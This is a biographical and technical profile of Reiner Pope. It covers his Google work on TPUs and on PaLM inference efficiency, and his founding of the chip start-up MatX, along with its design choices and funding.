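# Reiner Pope: from Google's AI chips and language models to MatX

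## Education and early work at Google, up to 2021

Reiner Pope is a software and hardware engineer who runs MatX, a company in Mountain View, California, that designs chips for large language models. He founded it with the chip architect Mike Gunter after leaving Google in November 2022. He had spent about a decade at Google, working first on web pages, then on machine-learning chips, and finally on the software that ran PaLM, one of Google's largest language models.

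Little is public about Pope's education. The Org's *Reiner Pope*, a profile on a site that collects company organisation charts, lists a Bachelor of Philosophy (Honours) in mathematics from the Australian National University in 2011. Despite the name, this is an undergraduate degree. The profile is the only source for it, and no thesis or university page has surfaced to confirm it or identify the subject of his honours work.

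Pope said in February 2026 on Cheeky Pint, the podcast of Stripe co-founder John Collison, that he "did Haskell when I was at school", which could mean university or secondary school. Haskell is a programming language in which programs are made of functions in roughly the mathematical sense, and values normally never change once created. He used it heavily again on a Google project he didn't name. He loved the language but also likes fast programs, which often need to overwrite their memory in place, and that is awkward in Haskell. His favourite language is now Rust, which keeps many of Haskell's ideas and allows memory to be overwritten directly.

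The Org lists Pope's Google posts as web development for Google Maps, a position at X (the "moonshot" division for long-shot inventions), and senior staff software engineer at Google Research. It dates only the last, from January 2019 to November 2022. Pope gave students a fuller account in Frontier Systems' *Reiner Pope of MatX*. He started in web development and moved to machine-learning teams that used older methods, until neural networks "took over and wiped all of that out". He then spent several years designing chips and several more at Google Brain, the company's AI research group. If he was at Google for "about a decade", he joined around 2012, soon after his degree.

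Pope also made code faster as a hobby. Google's engineers can read nearly all of the company's code, and on nights and weekends he would look up how it handled a basic job, such as setting aside eight bytes of memory, time it in nanoseconds, and try to speed it up.

### The first TPU

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using examples, and inference runs the trained network to get answers. Both consist mostly of multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), which ordinary processors do rather inefficiently.

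Google had considered a special chip for the job as early as 2006, according to Google Cloud, but the need became urgent only in 2013. In *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024), Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, recalls an estimate that if a few hundred million people talked to Google for three minutes a day, recognising their speech would take about all the company's computing power. That estimate led Google to build the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU.

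Pope recalled that a "skeleton team" of 20 to 30 people built the first TPU in a year to a year and a half, though he added that he didn't know the full details. Google's slides, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, confirm the schedule, giving a start in 2014 and a chip at work in the data centres 15 months later. The team size comes only from Pope's account. Google began using the chip in 2015, for inference only, and kept it quiet until Jouppi (2016) announced it in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*. The engineers had expected to make fewer than 10,000 but made more than 100,000. Google Cloud says the chip was 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and graphics chips (GPUs) of its day.

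Pope describes the design as one big systolic array with a memory next to it. He explained the purpose of such an array in a May 2026 blackboard lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in MatX. A conventional processor keeps numbers in a small store called the register file. For each operation, it selects three of them, two to multiply and one to add to the product. If the file holds eight numbers of four bits (binary digits) each, multiplying two of them takes 16 small adders and 4 × 4 = 16 AND gates, which are among the simplest circuits. The three selectors take 3 × 8 × 4 = 96 AND gates, plus more gates to combine the results, so most of the silicon goes into fetching the numbers.

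A systolic array gets round this by leaving one of the two matrices where it is. It is a grid of multipliers, each of which holds a single number from that matrix while the other numbers flow past. Pope's example in the lecture is a matrix with 0 and 1 in its top row and 3 and 2 in its bottom row, which he multiplies by the pair (3, 7):

- The 3 goes along the top row. The two cells there compute 3 × 0 = 0 and 3 × 1 = 3, and each result moves down to the cell below.
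- The 7 goes along the bottom row. The cells there compute 7 × 3 = 21 and 7 × 2 = 14, and each adds what came from above.
- Out of the bottom come 0 + 21 = 21 and 3 + 14 = 17, which is the answer.

A second pair, say (1, 2), can follow right behind the first and comes out as 6 and 5, while the four stored numbers stay in place. Multiplying by a whole matrix means sending in its rows one after another.

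A grid this small saves little fetching, since it does only four multiplications for every two numbers that enter. A 128-by-128 grid does 16,384 multiplications for every 128 numbers that enter, so larger grids need less fetching per multiplication. A grid's peak speed is easy to calculate in advance. A 1,000-by-1,000 grid does a million multiplications per clock tick, or 10¹⁵ per second at a billion ticks per second. Narrower numbers also help, because the number of gates in a multiplier grows with the product of the two widths. An eight-bit multiplier needs 64 AND gates, compared with 16 for the four-bit one.

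Google's next chip, TPU v2, was for training, and Google linked 256 of them into one machine. Norm Jouppi, one of the engineers, told Gartenberg that they chose to give up the last 10 to 20 percent of optimisation because nobody knew what models would look like in two to eight years, and a chip that fitted current models too closely might be obsolete within a year. This was a sensible bet for a company with many kinds of model to run, though Pope and Gunter would eventually make the opposite one.

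### Chip work with Mike Gunter

Gunter started working in hardware long before Pope did. MatX's *Jobs* page credits him with 28 years in hardware architecture, including 12 in machine learning, and with 11 chips, spanning processors, wireless, graphics and machine learning. At Google he was chief architect of a machine-learning chip that the page calls Google's fastest at the time but doesn't name.

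Michial Gunter is very probably the inventor listed in Trea's *Michial Gunter*, given the subjects of the patents and the fact that the inventor shares some of them with Pope. The list begins with a 2002 application on motion matching and continues with years of work on wireless links, much of it for Google and some of it on sending data over unused television frequencies. It then moves to chip design with *Application specific integrated circuit accelerators* (Gunter, Leichner and Spalink, 2020), a patent that X filed on 23 July 2018 for a chip with a systolic array and controllable lines that carry data among its cells.

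Patent Leaderboard's *Reiner Pope* lists nine Google patents, four with Gunter and four with Pope as the only inventor. The Patent Office granted them between 2023 and 2025, after he had left Google, but the work is older. Two stem from applications filed on 22 August 2019, according to the European Patent Office's *Sharding for synchronous processors* (2022) and *Compilation for synchronous processor* (2022).

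Pope's patent with Andrew Pritchard concerns a synchronous processor, for which the compiler (the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip) fixes in advance the clock tick on which each operation will happen. On most processors, the hardware decides much of the timing while a program runs. Parts of the synchronous chip need a new configuration between one operation and the next, and a change at the wrong moment would spoil a calculation. The patented method works out a window of time for each change and then fits the instructions into those windows. The sharding patent, with Gunter and Herman Schmit, covers dividing a model's matrix operations into pieces for a chip with many tiles that run in step. Other patents on the list concern the circuits themselves, such as those for compressing data in hardware or multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros.

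So Pope and Gunter were working together by August 2019 at the latest. They may have met at X, since The Org lists Pope as having worked there and X owned Gunter's first accelerator patents before Google did. That would also help explain The Org's statement that Pope was tech lead and architect for the "second generation of ML chips". The phrase probably refers to a second version of the chip from X, but this is a guess. It is very unlikely to mean TPU v2, which Google decided to build in late 2014.

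The patents also don't quite fit Pope's remark to Collison that he came to hardware after almost ten years in software. Ten years from his degree would be 2021, but he was already patenting chip designs in 2019. Perhaps he counts programming he did before he graduated, or counts the compiler as software.

### Which titles hold up

People who introduce Pope tend to sum up this work in a phrase, and their descriptions conflict. Collison calls him a former "TPU architect". Patel says he worked on software efficiency, compilers and TPU architecture. TweakTown's *Ex-Google chip designers launch MatX startup* calls both founders chip designers, and the summary of his talk on Frontier Systems puts him on the TPU team. But the podcast episode by Sekar and Lyons, *Reiner Pope (MatX)*, says he trained language models on the Google Brain team and that, of the two founders, only Gunter was on the TPU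 team.

Dating the jobs resolves most of the disagreement. Pope told Sekar and Lyons that he was on Google Brain "most recently", meaning just before he left. He has also said that his last team was the one behind JAX, Google's software for writing models that run on TPUs. His chip design work came earlier. So in 2022, Gunter was on the TPU team and Pope was writing software for TPUs.

MatX calls Pope "Architect and Compiler Lead for Google's ML chips", which looks accurate. His patents don't record job titles, but they cover both compilers and circuits, and they are the only evidence on the point that doesn't come from Pope, his company or people interviewing him. The title "TPU architect" is less well supported. The patent titles and abstracts use the terms synchronous processors and machine-learning systems but never mention TPUs. MatX also separates the architect title from TPUs, saying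 in another line that he "helped conceive" TPU v5e, a later member of the family. That may well be true, but no Google source confirms it, and "helped conceive" could cover anything from a few meetings to the basic plan of the chip. Collison's introduction of Gunter as "Google's former chief chip architect" also goes further than MatX, which claims only that he was chief architect of one chip.

### Speed, cost and memory

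When Pope turned from chips to language models, getting the numbers to the chip's multipliers was harder than multiplying them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory.

There are two main places to keep them. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sits in stacks beside the processor and holds a lot. SRAM is on the chip and is much faster, but it takes up area that could have gone to multipliers, so chips have little of it. Pope estimates that reading through all of a chip's HBM takes about 20 milliseconds and reading through all of its SRAM takes about one. Those figures are roughly each kind of chip's latency per token, which is the wait a user notices.

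Whoever pays for the chips cares more about throughput, the total number of tokens per second for all users. In Pope's example, if a $30,000 chip produces 100,000 tokens a second instead of 10,000, the hardware cost per token falls to a tenth. The usual way to raise throughput is to process many requests in one pass, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. The number of requests in a pass is the batch size.

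Batches take up memory because each request has its own stored data about the text so far, the KV cache, which the chip reads again for every new token. By Little's law, which Pope likes to cite, the number of requests in progress equals throughput multiplied by latency. A chip that produces 10,000 tokens a second at 20 milliseconds each has 200 requests in progress, all of which need room for their caches. At one millisecond per token and the same throughput, it would have ten. In the view of Pope, who is a competitor, chips from Google, Nvidia and Amazon keep everything in HBM and so produce cheap tokens rather slowly, while those from Groq and Cerebras keep the weights in SRAM and answer very fast at a higher cost per token.

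## Making PaLM fast to run, 2022

PaLM, short for Pathways Language Model, was one of the hardest tests of that trade-off in 2022. Google announced the model, which had 540 billion weights, in April of that year. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reports that Google trained it on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, the company's largest training system yet, and reached 57.8% of the chips' peak speed, a record for a language model of that size. PaLM was a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all of the weights, whereas many newer models skip most of their weights for each token.

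Pope is one of the PaLM paper's 67 authors. Google's announcement also lists him among 60 people, without describing their roles. The title "Efficiency Lead for Google PaLM" comes from MatX, but it fits a paper he published in November 2022, the month he left Google. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) explains how to run PaLM quickly on TPUs.

Pope is the first author. His nine co-authors, all then at Google, are Sholto Douglas, Aakanksha Chowdhery, Jacob Devlin, James Bradbury, Anselm Levskaya, Jonathan Heek, Kefan Xiao, Shivani Agrawal and Jeff Dean. Pope and his co-authors thank Mike Gunter for discussions. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2023 at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems, according to the conference's *Measurement and Analysis* programme page.

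### Why writing is slower than reading

PaLM is a Transformer, like nearly every large language model since. It is a stack of 118 layers, each with an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens in the text, and a feed-forward part, which applies a few very large matrices to each token separately.

The model can process all the tokens in a prompt at once, because they are available from the start. This step is called prefill. In the next step, decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before.

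PaLM does about 2 × 540 billion = 1.08 trillion operations per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A TPU v4 can do 275 trillion operations a second, so 64 of them can do the work for one token in about 0.06 milliseconds. But the chips also have to read every weight from HBM, and each chip reads 1,200 gigabytes per second. If a weight takes up one byte, reading them all takes 540 GB / (64 × 1,200 GB per second), or 7.0 milliseconds. With a single request, the multipliers would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time.

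Processing 64 requests in one pass raises the arithmetic time to about 3.9 milliseconds but doesn't change the time spent reading the weights. The two times are equal at about 115 requests, or 230 if each weight takes two bytes. Prefill hardly has this problem, because a single 2,048-token prompt gives the chips 2,048 tokens to process each time they read the weights.

Pope and colleagues measure how well they use the chips by model FLOPS utilization (MFU). MFU is the number of tokens per second they get, divided by the number they would get if the chips ran at peak speed and never waited for memory or for each other.

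Besides doing arithmetic and reading memory, chips spend time waiting for data from each other. Doubling the number of chips halves the time for arithmetic and for reading weights, but it doesn't halve the time for communication, which depends on how the engineers divide the model among the chips.

### Cutting up the matrices

No single chip could hold PaLM. Its weights take up more than a terabyte in the usual 16-bit format, and a TPU v4 has 32 gigabytes of HBM.

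The simplest scheme cuts each feed-forward matrix into strips, one per chip. Each chip keeps its own weights, and the chips exchange activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each token. If T is the number of tokens in the batch, E is the number of activations per token (18,432 in PaLM) and W is the speed of the network, the exchange takes about 2TE/W for each feed-forward part. Adding chips doesn't shorten the exchange, because every chip has to handle all the activations, so adding more eventually stops helping.

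Cutting the matrices along both dimensions gives each chip a roughly square block instead of a strip. With 64 chips and a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096, a 4-by-16 cut gives each chip a block of 256 by 256 weights. Each chip needs only some of the activations, and with n chips the time becomes 8TE/(√n × W). The factor of 8 comes partly from a second pair of exchanges between the chips. Blocks are therefore slower than strips on fewer than 16 chips, equally fast on 16, and twice as fast on 64.

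With either cut, the exchange time grows in proportion to the number of tokens. When the chips read hundreds of long prompts at once, the activations can take up far more space than the weights, and it becomes faster to leave the activations in place and send the weights between chips. The exchange time is then 4E√(TF)/(√n × W), where F is the inner width of the feed-forward part, 73,728 in PaLM. This time grows only with the square root of the number of tokens.

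Setting the last two formulas equal gives T = F/4, which for PaLM is about 18,000 tokens, or nine prompts of 2,048 tokens. In practice the switching point is less exact, because the wiring allows only certain groupings of chips. Decode stays far below 18,000 tokens, since even 512 requests supply only 512 tokens per pass. Pope and colleagues therefore always use fixed blocks for decode and choose the layout for prefill by the size of the batch. The weights start out in the same places either way, so switching is easy.

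They found some smaller savings too:

- PaLM computes the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer side by side, which saves exchanges between chips. A version that computed them one after the other took 14% longer per token at a batch size of 512.
- Sending numbers while the chips are calculating hides much of the waiting. With this and related tuning, the software ran about 1.4 times as fast as the version they started from, which left the scheduling to the compiler.
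- PaLM has 48 attention heads, the units in each layer that look back over the text, and 48 doesn't divide well among 64 chips. Padding the number to 64 added 18 billion useless weights and cost 3% in MFU, but the better split more than made up for it.

### Shrinking the KV cache

For long texts, the chips have to read more data from the KV cache than from the model's weights. The cache holds keys and values, the two lists of numbers that every head in every layer of ordinary "multihead" attention stores for each earlier token. For a model of PaLM's size, 512 requests of 2,048 tokens each would need a 3-terabyte cache, which is three times the size of the weights and too much for 64 chips to hold.

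PaLM uses multiquery attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019. Each head still has its own query, the list of numbers it compares with the keys, but all the heads in a layer share one key and one value per token. With the sizes in the paper, the keys and values for one token take 2 × 256 numbers × 2 bytes × 118 layers, or about 121 kilobytes. This reduces the 3 terabytes to about 127 gigabytes.

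The natural way to split attention is by head, so that each chip stores the keys and values of its own heads. When all the heads share one key and value, this split loses the saving, because each chip needs a copy of the whole cache. Pope and colleagues instead split the cache by request, so that each chip holds the complete caches of a few requests. The chips then have to send the newest token's queries, keys and values to the chip that holds the matching cache. This adds little communication, because it involves only one token per request, while the cache may hold thousands.

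They worked out the longest context (the text the model can draw on, in tokens) that would fit on 64 chips with 30% of the memory set aside for the cache:

| Type of attention | How they split the cache | 128 requests | 512 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihead | By head | 1,320 | 330 |
| Multiquery | By head, with a full copy on each chip | 660 | 165 |
| Multiquery | By request | 43,000 | 10,700 |

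These figures follow from the memory set aside for the cache, which is 30 percent of each chip's total, or about 10.3 gigabytes. With 128 requests on 64 chips, each chip holds two caches, and at 121 kilobytes per token it has room for about 43,000 tokens per request. If each chip held full copies of all 128 caches, it would have room for a 64th as many tokens per request. Multiquery attention with full copies fits fewer tokens than multihead attention, because PaLM's heads are twice as wide as those in the multihead version made for comparison.

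The well-known "32 times longer" figure compares 43,000 tokens with 1,320. It measures how much text fits in memory and doesn't show whether PaLM would have made good use of a text that long. Speed held up reasonably well. With 128 requests of 32,768 tokens or 512 of 8,192, attention took between 8% and 31% of the running time.

### Results on PaLM

The main tests used 64 chips, with prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 64 tokens:

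| | Reading, low latency | Writing, low latency | Reading, high throughput | Writing, high throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 1 | 64 | 512 | 512 |
| Bits per weight | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Total time | 0.29 s | 1.82 s | 85.2 s | 6.0 s |
| MFU | 43% | 14% | 76% | 33% |

Two of these results became the paper's headline figures, 29 milliseconds per token (1.82 seconds for 64 tokens, or about 28.5 each) and 76% MFU, but they came from different setups. At 29 milliseconds per token the chips run at only 14% of their peak, while at 76% MFU a user would wait 85 seconds for the first word. That wait is fine for processing documents overnight but too long for a chatbot.

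Generating text involves the same trade-off. With a batch of 512, each token takes about 94 milliseconds, more than three times as long as with the smaller batch, but the 64 chips together produce about 5,500 tokens per second instead of 2,200. Pope and colleagues give the example of a chatbot user who adds 64 tokens to a conversation of 1,920. The system reads the new tokens and writes a 64-token reply in 1.9 seconds.

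Storing weights in eight bits instead of 16 cut the time per token from 36.9 to 28.5 milliseconds. The conversion used AQT, a Google software library that Pope had helped write. Pope and colleagues reported no noticeable loss of quality but gave no test scores to support this. They still did the multiplications in 16 bits, so eight-bit weights saved little time at large batch sizes, where arithmetic takes most of the time.

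The measured time of 28.5 milliseconds is about four times the minimum for reading the weights, which is 7.0 milliseconds, or 7.3 with the padding. If nothing overlaps, the arithmetic for 64 requests adds about 4 milliseconds, the exchange of activations about 1 (by the formula for blocks) and the KV cache about 0.2. The total is then between 12 and 13 milliseconds, less than half the measured time.

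The 16-bit weights take up twice the space of the 8-bit ones, so they should take another 7.3 milliseconds to read. The measured difference is 8.4 milliseconds, which suggests that the chips read weights at close to full speed. That leaves some 20 milliseconds for everything else, most of which doesn't depend on the number of requests. In another test, with short texts, PaLM took 226 milliseconds to write eight tokens for eight requests and 235 milliseconds for 32 requests.

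This looks like a fixed delay. The most likely cause, though this is a guess, is the time it takes to start each exchange among the 64 chips, which happens several times per layer across 118 layers. The formulas include only the amount of data the chips send, not this startup time, so they are better for choosing between layouts than for predicting how long a token will take.

### Was it the world's fastest?

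MatX says that Pope "designed and implemented the world's fastest LLM inference software". The paper's one relevant comparison is with Nvidia's FasterTransformer. Nvidia had published results for Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion weights, running on 16 to 32 of its A100 chips. Pope and his colleagues ran that model and PaLM on 64 TPUs.

Google's software took 1.28 seconds to run Megatron on 64 requests, each with 60 input tokens and 20 output tokens. FasterTransformer took 2.65 seconds, but it used 32 chips to Google's 64. Measured by MFU, which corrects for the number and speed of the chips, Google led by only 24% to 21%. Google's shortest time on this test was 0.65 seconds, for PaLM with eight requests, compared with 1.04 seconds for FasterTransformer with one request.

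Google's software had a clearer advantage when a model was split over many chips. FasterTransformer reached 46% MFU when it split each layer over 16 chips, but never more than 33% over 32. Google's software still reached 44% over 64. Part of the advantage came from the TPUs, which had fast links among many more chips than the A100s did.

When speed mattered less, FasterTransformer sometimes reached a higher MFU than Google's software. With 256 requests, each with 128 input tokens and eight output tokens, it reached 51% MFU to Google's 45%, but it took 9.6 seconds, compared with less than five for Google's software.

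The evidence supports the claim only for latency on models of around 500 billion weights, against the one rival that Pope and colleagues tested, in late 2022. They didn't time other systems, such as Microsoft's DeepSpeed Inference, and nobody outside the other AI labs could time those labs' private software. Because the two systems ran on different chips, the comparison also can't show how much of the difference in speed came from software and how much from hardware. The work had ten authors, who also thank several other Google teams, so "designed and implemented" somewhat overstates Pope's individual role.

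### What has lasted

Much of the method is still in use, though the speeds are out of date. *Chapter 0*, which opens a 2026 book from Baseten, a company that runs models for customers, lists batching, using fewer bits per number and splitting models over several chips among the standard techniques. It also lists running prefill and decode on separate machines. Pope and colleagues had suggested a version of this, in which one server reads prompts one at a time and passes its work to another that writes 64 answers at once. Their paper didn't cover speculation, another technique on the list, in which the system drafts several tokens ahead and the model checks them in a single pass.

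The most dated part of the 2022 paper is its method of splitting matrices across chips. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each layer sends each token to only a few of its many small feed-forward networks, called experts. DeepSeek V3, for instance, uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion weights for each token. Pope said in an April 2026 lecture for Patel that experts have become too small to be worth splitting, so engineers put whole experts on different chips. He also said that models now typically keep between one and eight sets of keys and values per layer, rather than always the single set used in multiquery attention. He still begins his analysis by comparing the time for arithmetic with the time for reading memory, as the paper did.

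*How to Scale Your Model*, a free online textbook by Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025), teaches readers to use the same approach to estimate how long a model should take to train or run on given chips, and to work out how best to divide it among them. Douglas and Levskaya, from the PaLM work, both co-wrote the book, and its recommended citation lists Pope last of 11 authors. On the book's GitHub page, Austin and colleagues leave Pope out of the list of writers but say that he and Bradbury first derived many of the ideas.

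Pope's account fits both versions. He said on Cheeky Pint that the JAX team had developed many of the techniques for laying out models on many chips. He also said that people at Google wrote the guide and that he contributed to it after leaving the company. He called the guide the main reference for getting high performance out of TPUs.

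## Leaving Google and designing the MatX chip, 2022 to 2025

Pope told Sekar and Lyons that he and Gunter left Google one week before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He says they didn't know ChatGPT was coming, though they were familiar with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that developers could try online. GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued a document instead of answering a question, but people in the field could see how capable it was.

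They could also see how expensive such models were to run. GPT-3 had more than 100 billion weights, while companies were used to running models with under a billion. An ordinary web query cost so little that Google could offer the service for free, but a query to a large language model cost whole cents. Pope told students on Frontier Systems that people feared they could never build a product at that price. He and Gunter saw the high price as a reason to build cheaper hardware.

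Pope wanted chips that calculated with fewer bits and suited the larger matrices in language models, which had grown from about 128 numbers across to many thousands. While working out how to divide models among chips, he had also found that many chips have more memory and communication than the models need. Customers like the surplus because it makes a chip easier to use, but they pay for it. He says this analysis contributed to some later TPU designs, though he corrected a student who thought he had led TPU v2 and v3.

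The two tried to move the TPUs in this direction and had some success. But TPUs also had to run Google's other work, including a big advertising workload, and many teams wanted other changes. "It was difficult to focus just on LLMs", Pope said, as quoted by TweakTown. On Cheeky Pint he was fairly sympathetic to Google's caution. He said the next chip from Google or Nvidia "has to work for sure", whereas if one start-up fails, another will succeed. He thought the main risk was that language models might not become a big enough market, rather than that the chip couldn't be built. This is Pope's own account, given after ChatGPT's success had shown that the market was big enough.

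### The founding date and the first money

The best date for MatX's founding is late 2022. The Org has Pope starting there in November 2022, the month he left Google, and SiliconANGLE's *AI chip startup MatX reportedly raises $80M funding round* (2024) also gives 2022 as the founding year. NeuronFeed gives 2024, which can't be right, because the venture capital firm Homebrew wrote about its investment in August 2023, in *MatX* (2023). A company profile by Sacra gives both 2023 and late 2022. Perhaps 2023 is when the founders registered the company, or when they began to talk about it in public.

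The name is short for "matrix multiply", with the X as a times sign.

Raising money stayed hard for about two quarters after ChatGPT came out. Investors asked why anyone would buy a chip that wasn't a GPU, and how a start-up could compete with Nvidia. Pope says they changed their minds once Nvidia's results showed how many GPUs the new models needed. The earliest backers were betting mostly on the founders. Homebrew admitted in *MatX Raises $500 Million to Build Chips for an AI Future* (2026) that it had told the two founders it knew nothing about chips that they didn't.

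According to Data Center Dynamics, MatX had raised $25 million by the time its founders spoke to Bloomberg in 2024, most recently from the AI investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. That fits Nasdaq Private Market's *MatX Stock*, which lists five seed entries dated 4 December 2023, totaling $24.6 million.

Reports of the next round conflict. In November 2024 SiliconANGLE, citing TechCrunch, reported a Series B of $80 million, led by Spark Capital, that valued MatX at more than $300 million. Four months later, Homebrew's *MatX Raises $100+ Million Series A for High Throughput LLM Chips* (2025) described a Series A of more than $100 million, also led by Spark. These are almost certainly the same round, because Nasdaq Private Market lists about $95 million of Series A shares dated November 2024 and no Series B until the $500 million round of February 2026. So MatX developed most of its design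 on roughly $125 million, with a team that had grown to more than 50 people by March 2025.

### The design

In 2024 the founders described a chip for language models only, with one large processing core and none of the circuits that let GPUs do other jobs. They expected to finish the first version in 2025, but when MatX announced the design as the MatX One in February 2026, tape-out (sending the finished design to the factory) was still up to a year away.

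Pope told the Frontier Systems students that, in the meantime, suppliers of power, cooling and cabling had improved much faster than he expected, so Nvidia's newest racks draw five or even ten times as much power as racks did a few years ago. MatX had to "somewhat pivot" to match. This probably contributed to the missed date, though Pope didn't attribute the delay to it.

Pope's team began with spreadsheets and short Python programs. For each possible mix of memory, arithmetic and communication, they worked out the best way to divide a language model across perhaps thousands of chips, then compared the speeds. They wrote out the circuits later, partly in Bluespec, a hardware language that, like Haskell, comes from functional programming.

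Their first big choice was to keep the weights in SRAM and the KV cache in HBM. Pope calls this "kind of an obvious thing". On a GPU, the weights and the cache share the HBM bandwidth, while the MatX One can use all of its HBM bandwidth for the cache.

Splitting the model's layers across more chips lets the weights fit in SRAM, but it doesn't reduce the amount of cache each chip has to store. In this arrangement, called pipelining, each chip holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. With ten chips, each one stores the cache for only a tenth of the layers, but ten batches have to be in progress to keep all the chips busy. Each chip therefore stores a tenth of the cache for ten times as many requests, which takes as much memory as it would without pipelining.

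All that SRAM leaves less room for multipliers, so they have to be compact. A large systolic array is the most compact arrangement Pope knows of, and it suits the feed-forward parts of a model. It suits attention less well, because attention's matrices are smaller and each request has its own keys and values. A 128 by 128 matrix uses only 1.6% of a 1,024 by 1,024 grid of multipliers, leaving the rest idle. If the grid can split into 64 grids of 128 by 128, it can work on 64 such matrices at once.

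The MatX One has a "splittable systolic array" for this purpose (the sizes above are only an illustration). Splitting the grid without losing the efficiency of a large one is difficult. MatX says it has managed this, but shares the details only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

Numbers with fewer bits also save space, both in the multipliers and in the SRAM. MatX considers low-precision arithmetic the most important part of chip design, and says it believes this more strongly than any other AI chip company. But four bits can represent only 16 values. Pope expects most of the work to run at about four bits, as on Nvidia's chips, with more bits for the layers that need them.

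To find out how much precision a model can lose, MatX hired a small machine-learning team that trains models from scratch. It can't afford to train large models, so it trains small ones and predicts how a large one would turn out using scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's size and its quality. The method is reasonable, but outsiders can't check the results. MatX publishes its research on attention, which Pope describes as advocacy aimed at model designers. It keeps its number formats secret and will probably publish them a year or two after the chip comes out.

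The remaining big choice was to include a lot of interconnect, the links between chips. Pope thinks the MatX One has more of it than any other announced product. MatX did this for mixture-of-experts models, whose experts may be on different chips. The smaller the experts, the larger the share of time spent sending data.

MatX says it was willing to give up speed on small models, low-volume work and even ease of programming. It was more careful about memory, arithmetic and interconnect, the specifications that large labs compare. Pope wants the chip to at least match Nvidia on all of them and be well ahead on a few, so that a lab loses little by running its existing models on it. A lab could gain more by designing a model for the chip. Because the MatX One has unusually high arithmetic throughput for its memory bandwidth, such a model might, for example, use more experts per token, or store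 the KV cache in compressed form and expand it on the chip.

### Why a faster answer could also be a cheaper one

Pope estimated that it takes 20 milliseconds to read all of a chip's HBM and one millisecond to read all of its SRAM. For comparison, the older TPU v4 takes 27 milliseconds to read its 32 gigabytes of HBM at 1,200 gigabytes a second.

Suppose a system has to produce 100,000 tokens a second. By Little's law, it needs 100,000 × 0.020 = 2,000 requests in progress at 20 milliseconds per token, but only 100 at one millisecond. If the system has a terabyte of HBM for KV caches, each request gets 0.5 gigabytes in the first case and 10 gigabytes in the second. At PaLM's 121 kilobytes per token, that is room for about 4,100 tokens per request in the first case and 83,000 in the second. With lower latency, the same memory can hold much longer texts or the system can take on more requests,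 which is why Pope says that low latency improves throughput as well as the user's experience.

However, the chips also have to read the cache. If reading the whole terabyte takes 20 milliseconds, they can read only a twentieth of it, or 50 gigabytes, in one millisecond. Shared among 100 requests, that is 0.5 gigabytes each, or 4,100 tokens, the same as on the slower system. With ordinary attention, which rereads the whole cache for every new token, the gain in text length disappears.

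It comes back if the model reads only a small part of the cache each time. Pope says that memory bandwidth is the main concern for very long texts, and that designers should compress the cache heavily or read it sparsely. According to SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup MatX raises $500M to speed up large language models* (2026), MatX has worked on combining blockwise sparse attention, in which the model looks at only some blocks of the earlier text, with speculative decoding, which drafts tokens ahead. Both can reduce how much of the cache the chip reads per token, which explains why a chip company would research them.

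The simple sum also leaves out the number of chips. DeepSeek V3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at four bits each. MatX's announcement doesn't give the chip's SRAM capacity, but if it were one gigabyte, the weights alone would fill 350 chips. At the $30,000 per chip that Pope uses in his examples, the smallest system that could run the model would cost $10.5 million. If every chip also produced 100,000 tokens a second, the system would need 35,000 requests in progress even at one millisecond per token. Few companies besides the big labs have that much traffic. MatX accordingly says on its home page that it is aiming at services with at least thousands of simultaneous users.

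Chips also spend time on everything other than reading memory. For PaLM on 64 TPUs, that time was about 20 milliseconds per token. Adding even a tenth of it, 2 milliseconds, would triple a latency of one millisecond.

The 20 milliseconds isn't fixed either, because it applies only when the HBM is full. PaLM's eight-bit weights filled only about a quarter of the memory on those 64 chips, so reading them took about seven milliseconds. The owner of an HBM-based system can get faster answers by spreading the model over more chips, though at a higher cost per token.

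Groq and Cerebras kept both the weights and the cache in SRAM. Pope credits Cerebras with proving that keeping weights in SRAM works, but he objects to keeping the cache there, because it soon outgrows the SRAM when texts are long or there are many users. Nvidia now offers racks of Groq chips beside racks of its own, which gives customers both kinds of memory. Pope argues that a single package is better because moving data between packages wastes time and energy. He is probably right about the waste, but separate racks let customers choose how much of each memory to buy, while MatX has to fix the ratio years in advance.

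### The CUDA objection

This matters only if customers can leave Nvidia. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, and engineers have spent well over a decade writing software for it. Moving to another chip means rewriting much of that software. Early investors raised this objection, and Collison, who has invested in MatX, later put it to Pope.

Pope agrees that much of the market is locked in to Nvidia. Thousands of video games run on its chips, and nobody is going to rewrite them all. But he counts only about five frontier labs, each with one main language model. A lab that has spent $10 billion on a cluster can hire 50 of the best engineers to tune its software for a tiny fraction of that, and good tuning can easily double the speed. The labs already rewrite much of their code for each new generation of chips, so he thinks supporting a MatX chip would mean one more rewrite of the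 same kind.

If 100 engineers cost a million dollars a year each, which is a guess, they add 1% to the price of a $10 billion cluster, but they would double the bill for a company that spends $100 million on chips. So the reply holds for the labs but for almost no one else, which is presumably why MatX can give up ease of programming.

By April 2026 Pope was calling the lock-in "pretty weak", because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all use more than one kind of chip. He estimated that each platform usually takes 50 to 100 people. MatX plans to supply a compiler and debugging tools, and expects each lab to write the last, most specialised layer itself, since that code would reveal how the lab's model works.

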